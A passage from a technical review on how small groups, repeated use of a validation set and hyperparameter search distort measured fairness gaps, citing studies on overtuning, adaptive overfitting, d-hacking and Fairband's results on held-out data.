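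Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) quantify this effect in *AgentFairBench*. If k groups have the same true rate and each measured rate has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured rates is d₂(k) · σ, where d₂ is a constant long used in industrial quality control. It is 1.13 for two groups, 2.33 for five, 2.53 for six and 3.08 for ten. It grows with k because adding a group cannot shrink the range. They came to this result after making a mistake in an earlier draft of their benchmark, which tests language-model agents for discrimination. They had compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity, although the expected ratio with no disparity is 2.25.

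For a perfectly fair model that approves 30% of everyone, dividing 1,000 validation people into equal groups gives these expected measurements:

- two groups of 500: 0.02
- five groups of 200: 0.08
- ten groups of 100: 0.14

With ten groups, a limit of 0.05 on the largest difference would reject this fair model about 999 times in 1,000. A model that approved 97% of every group would be rejected less often, because p(1 − p) is much smaller at that approval rate, which makes the noise smaller too. A strict limit on a noisy metric therefore favours models that make the same decision for almost everyone, regardless of merit.

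Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six summary measures of disparity, including the highest rate minus the lowest, their ratio, and the variance across groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups, with known true performance in each group, and repeated this 1,000 times. All six measures overstated the true disparity, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. For the variance they could derive the error exactly:

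E[measured variance] = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

A simple correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a further correction, because the usual bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the measure, adds a second layer of sampling noise. In simulations by Lum and colleagues where 100 groups truly had equal performance, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true value of zero, even with the simple correction. When they also subtracted the resampling noise, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

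The correction also changed a conclusion on real data, about how the true positive rate of a classifier trained on the Adult dataset varied across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which looked like firm evidence of disparity by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, which means the test set was too small in some groups to show whether the classifier was fair.

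There is no reason to expect the upward bias from many groups and the downward bias from selection to cancel out. Among 20 independent candidates that are all perfectly fair across ten groups of 100, the smallest measured difference will typically be about 0.08, even though the true difference is zero. In the earlier two-group example, the smallest was about 0.02 when the true difference was 0.10. The net error depends on the true disparity, which is what the bank is trying to find out. Lum and colleagues' correction doesn't remove this problem, because it makes the estimate unbiased for one model, and the lowest of many unbiased estimates is still biased downwards.

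### Intersectional groups

Intersectional groups combine attributes (Black women over 60, for example), and their number grows very quickly as attributes are added. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, without including age.

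Even in the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. A model's approval rate for a group of one is either 0% or 100%. If the model approves one such person and refuses another, the largest gap between groups is 100 percentage points, the worst possible value, regardless of how the model treats everyone else.

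The upward bias grows with more groups, which raise the constant d₂(k), and with smaller groups, which raise σ. The selection bias grows too, because noisier scores give the search a wider range of lucky results to pick from. With 25 people in the smaller group, as in the last row of the German Credit table, a model with a gap of 0.10 passes 24% of the time and a perfectly fair one only 41%, so the bank can learn very little from the result about which model it has.

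Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect discrimination against them. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a group's results must be for a test at the 5% level to detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses 30% of the population, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten. If it refuses 90%, the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage has 35 members, and the model must refuse all of them.

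One proposed remedy, which Himmelreich and colleagues attribute to Kearns and colleagues, is to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the metric, but it barely protects them. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never make a model fail, even if the model is wrong about every member and right about everyone else. The weighting also makes a model look worse when a group is better represented in the data. If a model is right about 15% of a group and 85% of people overall, the weighted disparity is 0.007 when the group is 1% of the data and 0.14 when it is 20%. Leaving out small groups is a simpler way to avoid the noise, but like weighting, it adds no information to the validation set, and Lum and colleagues object that it removes people who may already be marginalised from the analysis.

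### Variation between seeds and splits

The calculations so far gave all candidates the same true gap, which made every difference between their scores a matter of luck. In practice candidates do differ, and a low score is partly earned. If true gaps vary between candidates with standard deviation τ, and both the true gaps and the independent measurement errors are normal, the best estimate for one candidate is

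average gap + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (measured gap − average gap)

Suppose the average gap is 0.10, the standard error is 0.048 and the winner has a measured gap of 0.02. If τ, the standard deviation of the models' true gaps, is 0.02, the winner's true gap is probably about 0.09. If τ is 0.05, it is probably about 0.06. The estimate therefore depends on how much the models' true gaps differ. Experiments that retrain the same pipeline with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, give some idea of this.

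Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times with identical hyperparameters, changing only the random seed, which set the order in which the model saw the images. AUC, a measure of overall performance, varied by at most 0.023 for any medical finding, but the difference in true positive rates between men and women varied by up to 0.226 for a single finding. A few patients could account for some of that variation, because the study included any finding with more than 50 test examples of each sex. Each model also had its own decision threshold, which could have contributed. Still, a search that kept the most accurate of these models would leave the size of the gap almost to chance.

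In a more recent experiment, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) separated the effect of the seed from that of the test sample. They adapted a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured word error rates for different ethnic groups. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the 95% interval for sampling error in one run was 1.76 points wide. They also compared the seed with a design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio. On their main ethnicity measure, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation and compression explained 8.3%.

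When they enlarged the set of test recordings for accents from 2,333 to 8,998, the sampling interval for the ratio between the worst and best group became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. More validation data gives a better measurement of one trained model. It doesn't make the next training run come out the same. (The results weren't uniform. Compression mattered more than the seed for age and gender, and most of the seed's dominance disappeared when they adapted the model on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460.)

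Fixing the seed may not make fairness results repeatable. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes an experiment by Qian and colleagues (2021), who repeated training with the same data and software seed. Fairness measures still varied by up to 12.6%, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold on the test set while another trained the same way did not.

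The measured gap depends on how the data is split. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses 20 random splits each of COMPAS and Adult. For one small group in COMPAS, a fixed threshold indicated unfairness in roughly half the splits, while a method that accounted for group size gave the same result in every split. Cooper and colleagues found that the difference in error rates between white and non-white people on COMPAS averaged 1.0 percentage point over ten splits, with a standard deviation of 1.4. On Adult, the difference between men and women was 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the split had little effect on the conclusion.

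Other experiments found much less variation. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021), fairness measures had a standard deviation of about 0.005 across five seeds on one split. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), every rate for gender and residency groups was identical across 20 seeds, which suggests that little in that pipeline was random. The only measurable change was a 0.005 shift in the false positive rate for the smallest group, an age category of 778 people. In *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues argue that the high variability in earlier studies of fairness methods often came from untuned hyperparameters. If so, a search could make a pipeline's fairness more stable while also making the selected pipeline's score less trustworthy.

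Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks 50 times with different starting weights but the same data order, and 50 times with the same starting weights but different data orders. Almost all the variation in the average odds gap came from the data order. The gap also jumped between consecutive passes through the data, long after overall performance had settled. The share of predictions that changed was almost twice as high for women with high incomes, the least represented group, as for any other group.

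Ganesh and colleagues then treated every saved version of the network as a candidate and recorded the lowest gap among them. The lowest gap kept falling as they included more versions, up to 2,500, and it made no difference whether the extra versions came from new training runs or from later passes in the same run. A search that saves the network after every pass can therefore add dozens of candidates without trying a new configuration. They scored all the versions on the same test split, so some of the improvement may be due to chance in which people that split contained.

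## What repeated use of one validation set does to a search

A pipeline search may score hundreds or thousands of candidates on the same validation records, and each candidate is another chance for a high score by luck. The standard statistical bound on how far these scores differ from their true values is tight for accuracy on a large dataset but much looser for metrics measured on a small group. The bound also assumes that earlier scores don't influence the choice of later candidates, but Bayesian optimisation uses them to make that choice.

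### The bound for candidates fixed in advance

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about scoring machine learning competitions, give the bound for a list of models drawn up before anyone sees the data. It takes two steps. For one model and n independently drawn people, the chance that a measured rate misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For K models, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

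ε = √[ ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K measured rates are within ε of their true values, including the one the search picks because it scored well. The table shows ε for δ = 0.05.

| Candidates (K) | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| 50,000 | 0.27 | 0.085 | 0.027 |

The margin depends far more on the number of people than on the number of candidates. The number of candidates enters only through a logarithm, so raising it from 500 to 50,000 widens the margin by about a fifth.

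The same inequality covers a fairness gap, which is a difference between two groups' rates, if n is replaced by 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B). The bank's validation set has 600 repaying borrowers in group A and 120 in group B, so n becomes 100. With 500 configurations, the margin on the equal opportunity gap is 0.22, more than four times the bank's limit of 0.05. The bound is only moderately cautious, although it allows for the worst possible rates and ignores similarity between models. For a single group of 100 with an approval rate of 30% and independent errors, a normal approximation gives 0.18 instead of 0.22. To reduce the margin on the gap to 0.02 with groups of equal size, the bank would need about 25,000 repaying borrowers in each.

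### Why choosing from earlier scores weakens the bound

The bound assumes that the configurations could have been listed before seeing the validation data. Random search satisfies this assumption, but Bayesian optimisation doesn't, because its 51st configuration depends on the first 50 scores, which depend on which 1,000 people are in the validation set. The bound therefore doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation.

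One repair is to list every candidate the search could have proposed. An accuracy measured on 1,000 people can take 1,001 different values, so a search with a fixed random seed has one possible first candidate, up to 1,001 possible second candidates, and up to 1,001⁴⁹ possible fiftieth candidates. This list doesn't depend on the data, so the bound covers every candidate on it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument. However, the logarithm of the list's length now grows in proportion to the number of steps. With 1,000 people, this raises the margin from 0.06 to 0.41 for 50 candidates and from 0.07 to 1.31 for 500. A margin of 1.31 is useless because no accuracy can be wrong by more than 1. The list is even longer if the search also uses a fairness score at every step.

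A margin that grows this fast might just reflect a crude proof. Blum and Hardt show that it doesn't, with an attack that any competitor could carry out:

1. Submit k models that guess every label by flipping a coin.
2. Keep the ones that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a final model that takes a majority vote among those.

On new people, every coin-flip model is right half the time, and so is the vote. On the scored records, each surviving model agrees with the labels slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these small excesses. The resulting error is of the order of √(k/n), compared with √(ln k/n) for a fixed list. With 500 coin-flip models and the bank's 1,000 validation records, the best single model will score about 55% through selection alone, and the vote will score about 65%. Blum and Hardt ran a similar simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards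 the public score. The final vote scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Only the last step of the attack uses earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, also point out that one such step is enough to cause overfitting. They consider how many records an analyst needs to estimate m averages to a given precision. That number grows with the logarithm of m if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but in proportion to m if later questions depend on earlier answers and the answers are plain averages. Mania and colleagues compare the attack to the ordinary practice of combining selected models into an ensemble, so it is less unusual than it sounds. Still, real searches train their candidates on data instead of generating them at random, so the attack represents a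 worst case.

### Limiting what each score gives away

Some scoring methods withstand such attacks by restricting the feedback. Dwork and colleagues use differential privacy, which requires that changing any single record barely alters the probability of any result. To achieve this, they add a little random noise to each answer. If an analyst sees only these noisy answers, the next question cannot depend much on the peculiarities of the sample. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average measured for that question will then be close to the true one. With a simple version of this method, the amount of data needed grows with roughly the square root of m.

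Another of their algorithms releases even less information. It answers each question from one portion of the data and checks the answer against a held-back portion. While the two agree, the analyst learns nothing more from the held-back records. When they disagree, the algorithm gives a noisy answer from the held-back portion and moves on to a fresh portion for later questions. The amount of data required depends mainly on how often overfitting happens, and only weakly on the number of questions. The group's next paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), develops this into a reusable holdout, in which the analyst may do anything with the training data but can consult the holdout data only through an algorithm.

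Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, tracks only the best model's error instead of scoring every model accurately. It compares each new model's error with the lowest error announced so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set step, the Ladder announces it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old number. With a step of 0.01, there can be at most about 100 new announcements, however many models people submit, which limits the number of possible feedback histories. For a suitable step, the announced error is off by at most the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if every submission depends on all the earlier feedback. In the coin-flip simulation, a version that sets its own step by a rough significance test kept its error within what chance would produce among k random models.

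An ordinary pipeline search doesn't work this way. FairBO, for example, refits its statistical models to the raw error and raw gap of every configuration it tries, including the bad ones.

### The mild record of competitions

Machine learning competitions on Kaggle provide a natural test of how much harm repeated scoring does. The organisers randomly split the test data into public and private parts. Competitors see their public score after each submission and can adapt to it, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay secret until the competition ends. If competitors overfit the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

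Dwork and colleagues wrote that this comparison "frequently reveals significant overfitting", citing blog posts and user forums. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked systematically in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and mostly did not find significant overfitting. They examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they compared public and private accuracy across all submissions and among the top 10%, then compared the differences with those a purely random split would produce.

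Across all submissions, public and private accuracy nearly always rose together. In the four largest of these competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, public and private accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point among the top 10% of submissions, and in one case the private scores were higher. The comparison with random splits found more large differences than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small. Blum and Hardt had also seen little sign of overfitting in one competition with 1,785 valid submissions, where public scores were if anything slightly worse than private ones.

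Five accuracy competitions had clearly inflated public scores. In one, the organisers hadn't split the data at random. The other four had very little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 209 and 100, and a set of about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers and don't count them as adaptive overfitting, partly because the difference between public and private scores shrank among the best submissions. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Their reading is fair for accuracy, but for a fairness gap, the outliers most resemble the bank's problem, which has 120 repaying borrowers in group B.

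Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly, without competitors, by training 36,000 neural networks on two image datasets and three language datasets. In each run they drew 30 random configurations, picked the best by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy, and compared their accuracy on the test set. Picking by test accuracy raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 images, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with 2,767 examples. In 35 of 40 cases the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

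Fregonara and colleagues also tested whether tuning on the test set changes which type of network ranks first. When they tuned all eight types on the test set, the top type never changed, and only two pairs of near-equal networks swapped places. When they gave this advantage to one type at a time, that type overtook a competitor in 18 of 40 cases. Tuning every type on the test set raised all the scores by a similar amount, which has little effect on a ranking but would still matter when scores are compared with a fixed limit. They used only random search, and say that methods which reuse earlier results, such as Bayesian optimisation, could produce larger increases.

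### Why overfitting stays below the worst case

One reason that reusing a validation set causes less overfitting than expected is that the models people try are similar. Mania and colleagues compared 66 well-known classifiers on ImageNet, a large image dataset. If the classifiers had made their mistakes independently, two of them would both have been right or both wrong on 62% of images. The actual average was 85%. When two models agree that often, they share most of the chance error in their scores, so trying the second adds little risk of overfitting.

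Under the usual bound, researchers can evaluate about 257,000 models on 50,000 test images and still estimate every accuracy to within one percentage point. Accounting for pairwise similarity between models raises that number only fourfold without further assumptions. It rises to about 100 million if one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent.

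Automated searches also produce highly similar models. Mania and colleagues ran a neural architecture search on CIFAR-10 and found that pairs of its 20 highest-scoring configurations were both right or both wrong on 97.6% of images. Much of this agreement comes from their accuracy of about 97%, since two such models with independent mistakes would still match on about 94% of images. Lending models that are right 79% of the time can disagree far more often. Similarity also gives only partial protection against a wrong pass. In the earlier calculation with 20 candidates, the chance of a wrong pass was still 0.34 when any two models disagreed about only 5% of people.

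The number of classes also affects how easily a reused test set can be overfit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) extended the theory from two classes to m and proved that an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many queries to inflate accuracy by the same amount as with two. Random guesses are right less often when there are more classes, so each score reveals less about the labels. The paper's best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, inflated accuracy by about three percentage points after 5,000 queries. Even this required restricting the guesses for each image to an existing model's most likely answers.

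By this explanation, problems with two outcomes are the least protected against overfitting. The bank's model has two outcomes, approve or refuse, as do most fairness benchmarks, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS.

Another explanation is that researchers care only whether a model beats the previous best, which the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the "leaderboard principle". Blum and Hardt note that people who do this are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Because they ignore small fluctuations, their later models depend on very little of the feedback. This may well be true of human competitors, but it's a poor description of Bayesian optimisation, which uses every score at full precision.

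### How often a search ends with a worse configuration

Competitions and benchmarks involve large test sets and a lot of human judgement. Schneider and colleagues studied the automated case, using published records of hyperparameter searches. Their definition of overtuning follows the leaders of a search. Let c₁, c₂, …, c_t be the successive leaders, each with the lowest validation error up to that point, and let T(c) be a configuration's true error, which they estimate on separate test data. Then

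overtuning = T(c_t) − min[ T(c₁), …, T(c_t) ]

This is zero if the current leader is truly the best leader so far. To compare searches on different datasets, they divide it by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first configuration:

relative overtuning = overtuning / ( T(c₁) − min[ T(c₁), …, T(c_t) ] )

In the bank's earlier example, the leader after 50 trials had a true accuracy of 77.5%, and the leader after 200 had 77.0%. If the first configuration had a true accuracy of 75.5%, the search's largest gain was 2.0 points, of which it later lost 0.5, so relative overtuning is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25. If the final leader's true accuracy had been 75.0%, relative overtuning would be 2.5/2.0 = 1.25, and the bank would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call any value above 1 severe.

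They reanalysed seven collections of search results: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and a collection from a study of reshuffled data splits. For the main analysis, all the searches were random searches or fixed grids of configurations that can stand in for random search. In 38.5% of runs, no leader improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001 (on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1). They set these runs aside, because dividing by a number close to zero gives meaningless results. Among the rest:

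- about 60% had no overtuning
- about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1
- about 10% had severe overtuning.

The 10% therefore describes only searches that had something to gain. Overtuning also varied widely between collections. FCNet had almost none, while in TabRepo and the reshuffling collection more than half the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning. A user can't tell from the overall average which of these a new dataset will resemble.

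Tuning can be worthwhile even when the search overtunes. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a search that reaches a true error of 0.20 and then ends at 0.22. It has overtuned by 0.02, but its result is still better than the 0.35 a user got by trying only one configuration.

### What makes it better or worse

The reshuffling collection covers every combination of ten datasets with binary outcomes, training samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 records, four learning algorithms, three metrics and four validation methods. With ten repetitions of each combination, it contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Schneider and colleagues fitted regression models to the results. The table shows the estimated effects of changing one factor from a baseline of 500 records, a single split with 20% for validation, accuracy as the metric, and a regularised linear model called Elastic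 Net. The last column shows the change in meta-overfitting, the amount by which the winning configuration's validation score overstates its performance. Meta-overfitting was 3.0 percentage points at the baseline.

| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning, multiplied by | Change in meta-overfitting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records | 0.76 | −1.3 |
| 5,000 records | 0.53 | −2.6 |
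| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 | −2.0 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 | −2.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 3.8 | +1.2 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | +1.7 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 5.0 | +2.1 |

More data and repeated cross-validation both reduce overtuning, and flexible learners are more prone to it than a linear model. The choice of learner changed the odds of overtuning more than anything else in the table. The regressions leave out interactions, so the effects in different rows can't just be added together. For example, no combination of data and cross-validation will push the linear model's overstatement far below zero, although adding the figures would suggest otherwise.

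Results for learners differ somewhat across the other collections. In WDTB and TabZilla, boosted trees were fairly robust and neural networks were more prone to overtuning. In several collections, searches were more sensitive on two-class problems scored by AUC than on many-class problems scored by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Schneider and colleagues connect this with the result of Feldman and colleagues, although the searches differed in metric as well as number of classes.

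The odds of overtuning also rose with the number of trials but levelled off, and in the fitted model they peak about three-quarters of the way through the 500 trials. A plateau makes sense for random search because as the best score so far improves, fewer new configurations beat it, by luck or otherwise, and the selected configuration changes less often.

### Bayesian optimisation compared with random search

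For predictive performance, the evidence that Bayesian optimisation overtunes more than random search is mixed and not especially alarming, although in theory it should overtune more. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 trials scored by AUC. The odds of any overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3 than with random search, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller with either optimiser. HEBO's final choices were also slightly closer to the truly best configuration it had tried, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference from random search on that measure.

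Schneider and colleagues suggest two reasons. Bayesian optimisation may find more configurations that are truly good, and its statistical model averages over neighbouring configurations, which reduces some of the noise and steers the search towards regions that consistently do well. They also found that Bayesian optimisation may slightly increase meta-overfitting, so a user may get a better model with a more inflated score.

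Schröder and colleagues found a similar pattern on 64 datasets. Validation scores overstated the winner's performance more with SMAC3 than with random search, but SMAC3's winner was slightly better on test data. Ten-fold cross-validation reduced the overstatement compared with a single split. Larger validation sets reduced the overstatement from picking the best score, but overstatement from adapting to earlier scores could persist.

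### Do more iterations make it worse?

Two experiments had different results on whether overfitting to the validation set increases with the number of search iterations. Fabris and Freitas (2019), as summarised by Schneider and colleagues, ran the AutoML tool Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets and compared its validation scores with test scores. The validation scores often overstated performance on datasets of 1,000 records or fewer, but the size of the overstatement had no significant correlation with the number of iterations. Schröder and colleagues found that adaptive overfitting in Bayesian optimisation did increase with the number of iterations.

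The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since the two studies measured different quantities. Fabris and Freitas measured the total difference between the winner's validation and test scores. Most of that difference could come from picking the best of many noisy scores, an effect that grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the best score will be too high by about 2.2 standard errors on average with 50 candidates and about 3.0 with 500, so ten times as many candidates adds only about a third. Schröder and colleagues measured the adaptive part separately from this selection effect, so the selection effect's slow growth was less likely to hide it.

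The small sample is another likely reason. If each of the 17 datasets counts as one observation, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could easily be missed. The evidence seems to better support the view that more iterations make overfitting somewhat worse, at a diminishing rate, and that too little validation data is the bigger problem.

### The extreme case

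All these searches tune a limited number of settings, which restricts how closely they can fit the validation set. Random search and Bayesian optimisation become ineffective beyond roughly 100 hyperparameters, but the method in *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (Lorraine, 2023) can tune as many hyperparameters as a network has weights. It calculates, for every hyperparameter at once, which direction of change would reduce the validation error. In a test on a small validation set of images, it tuned more than 50 million hyperparameters and reached 100% validation accuracy.

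At that point the validation set has become a second training set. A perfect score on it is no more informative than a perfect score on the training data, even though the network's weights were never fitted directly to the validation records. An ordinary pipeline search, with a few dozen settings and a few hundred trials, is far from this extreme, but the difference is one of degree. It depends on how much freedom the search has relative to the number of people it is scored on. A search that can adjust 50 settings has a lot of freedom if the metric is computed on 120 people.

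### From accuracy to a fairness gap

Every experiment in this section measured predictive performance and none measured a fairness gap, so applying the results to fairness gaps is an inference. The bounds apply directly because they hold for any rate or difference between rates, but the observed amounts of overfitting may not apply.

The reshuffling collection gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. At 500 records with a 20% split, each configuration is scored on 100 people, so the standard error is 0.04 for a model that is right 80% of the time. In the fitted model, 500 random trials at that noise level overstated accuracy by 3 points for Elastic Net and about 5 points for CatBoost. The bank's equal opportunity gap has almost the same standard error, 0.045 for configuration 2, even though the bank has ten times as many validation records. If a search could also understate the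 gap by about 3 to 5 points, the error would equal most or all of the bank's 0.05 limit.

A search might overfit less to a fairness constraint than to accuracy, because it selects for high accuracy but only requires the fairness gap to fall under a limit, not to be as small as possible. It might overfit more if configurations differ less in their true gaps than in their accuracy, because luck would then play a larger part in deciding which ones pass. Only experiments that score the chosen model's fairness on new people can settle which effect is stronger.

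## Whether fairness found in a search holds on new data

Few studies report the fairness of the pipeline a search selects both on the data used to select it and on held-out data. In those that do, the loss of fairness on held-out data ranges from none, on half a million bank account applications, to more than half of the fairness score, on COMPAS. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that measure related quantities, such as how much a fairness gap changes between splits, or between training and test data.

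### Choosing the split that looks best

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) introduced the term d-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, for choosing a model based on a good fairness score that holds only in the sample used to choose it. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher varies an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. Like p-hacking, d-hacking can happen without intent to deceive.

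Their experiments used 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area (the HMDA dataset) and the 1,000 records of German Credit. They trained four types of model, using the Fairlearn toolkit to reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women. They repeated this on ten random splits of each dataset, with 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, so the test sets had about 550 and 200 people. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, on average and on the split where logistic regression did best.

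| | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, best split for logistic regression | German Credit, average of ten splits | German Credit, best split for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other models, but on one split it looked the fairest of the four. An analyst who ran only that split could choose logistic regression in good faith, and a dishonest analyst could run all ten splits and report only that one. Similarly, the neural network with the largest average gap on the mortgage data, 10.8 points, had the smallest gap of the four networks on its best split, 0.7 points.

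The German Credit results are weaker evidence than they look. With 138 men and 62 women in a test set and an approval rate of 70%, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so the measured gap would average 5.6 points even for a fair model. For a model with a true gap of 7 points, the measured gap would average about 8 points, with roughly a 40% chance of being 0.8 or less on at least one of ten independent test sets. The four averages are also so close together that logistic regression may not be the least fair model.

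Chance in the test set probably doesn't explain all of the variation on the mortgage data. If 100 of the 550 test applicants were women and the model approved 70% of applicants, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, and logistic regression's gap on its best split was 13 points below its average. Each split also produces a newly trained model, so the one with a gap of 6.7 may truly have been fairer than the other nine. Testing that same model on fresh applicants would show whether it was, but Black and colleagues compared it only with the average of all ten. Their experiments show that fairness scores vary a lot between splits, but not how far the selected model's score falls after a search.

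### Fairband's winners on test data

The experiments on Fairband measure how much fairness falls on new data. Fairband is a search that ranks configurations by a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness. Cruz and colleagues scored all the candidates on one validation set, measured the winner on a separate test set, and averaged the results over 15 runs per dataset. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the experiments with some changes, including a looser limit on false positives for COMPAS.

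The fairness score compares error rates between groups, and 100 means the rates are equal. It compares false positive rates by race for COMPAS and by age for the bank fraud data. It compares true positive rates by sex for Adult and by the school's poverty level for Donors Choose, a dataset of school funding requests. The table shows the version of Fairband that sets its own weight, next to ordinary Hyperband, which ignores fairness. The COMPAS row with the 10% limit comes from the later experiments, and the other rows come from the original ones.

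| Dataset | Fairband, validation | Fairband, test | Hyperband, validation | Hyperband, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 69.7 | 74.9 | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| Adult | 95.6 | 93.9 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| Donors Choose | 97.9 | 87.3 | 28.8 | 34.7 |
| COMPAS, false positive rate of 10% | 95.8 | 90.0 | 45.4 | 51.2 |
| COMPAS, false positive rate of 2% | 97.0 | 41.6 | 17.7 | 24.1 |

Hyperband is a useful control because it ran on the same data without selecting for fairness. Its fairness scores stayed level or rose on the test set in every row, so the falls in Fairband's scores probably come from selecting for fairness, not from test sets on which fairness is harder to achieve. On the fraud data, Fairband's score rose by 5.2 points and Hyperband's by 3.2, so most of Fairband's increase seems to come from the test data, not the search.

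Cruz and colleagues attribute the collapse on COMPAS to the dataset's small size and the strict 2% limit on the false positive rate. They set each model's decision threshold to reach that rate on the validation data, then reused the threshold on the test data. The fairness score depends on the number of false positives, and a 2% limit on a small dataset allows very few. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people who did not reoffend, in two equal groups, and a perfectly fair model wrongly flags 20 of them. About one time in four, chance would split those 20 by 13 to 7 or worse, a ratio of 0.54 or lower. With a 10% limit, there would be 100 false positives, and a split of 65 to 35 or worse would happen about one time in 300.

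Some of the fall comes from noise in the test score. In this example, the fair model would average a ratio of only about 72% on the test set. Fairband's 41.6% is well below that, so its winners probably did treat the groups differently, though less than Hyperband's did.

Even a large dataset can give a noisy fairness score. Donors Choose has roughly ten times as many records as COMPAS, but the task allowed only 1,000 positive predictions, and about half of those were correct. If the 500 correct predictions were split evenly between two groups, a perfectly fair model would score about 93 on average, so noise in the test score could account for perhaps half of the fall from 97.9 to 87.3. The fraud task should have less noise, because even a tenth of its dataset would contain nearly 2,500 false positives at the task's limit of 5%.

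The results also vary between versions of the same search. With accuracy and fairness weighted equally, Fairband's fairness score on Adult fell from 94.2 to 79.0 in the original experiments but only from 94.0 to 89.5 in the later ones. Precision also fell in the original experiments, from 91.9% to 79.7%, so a few runs may have gone badly wrong. On COMPAS with the 10% limit, the equally weighted version's fairness score fell from 95.5 to 80.7, a loss of 14.8 points compared with 5.8 in the table.

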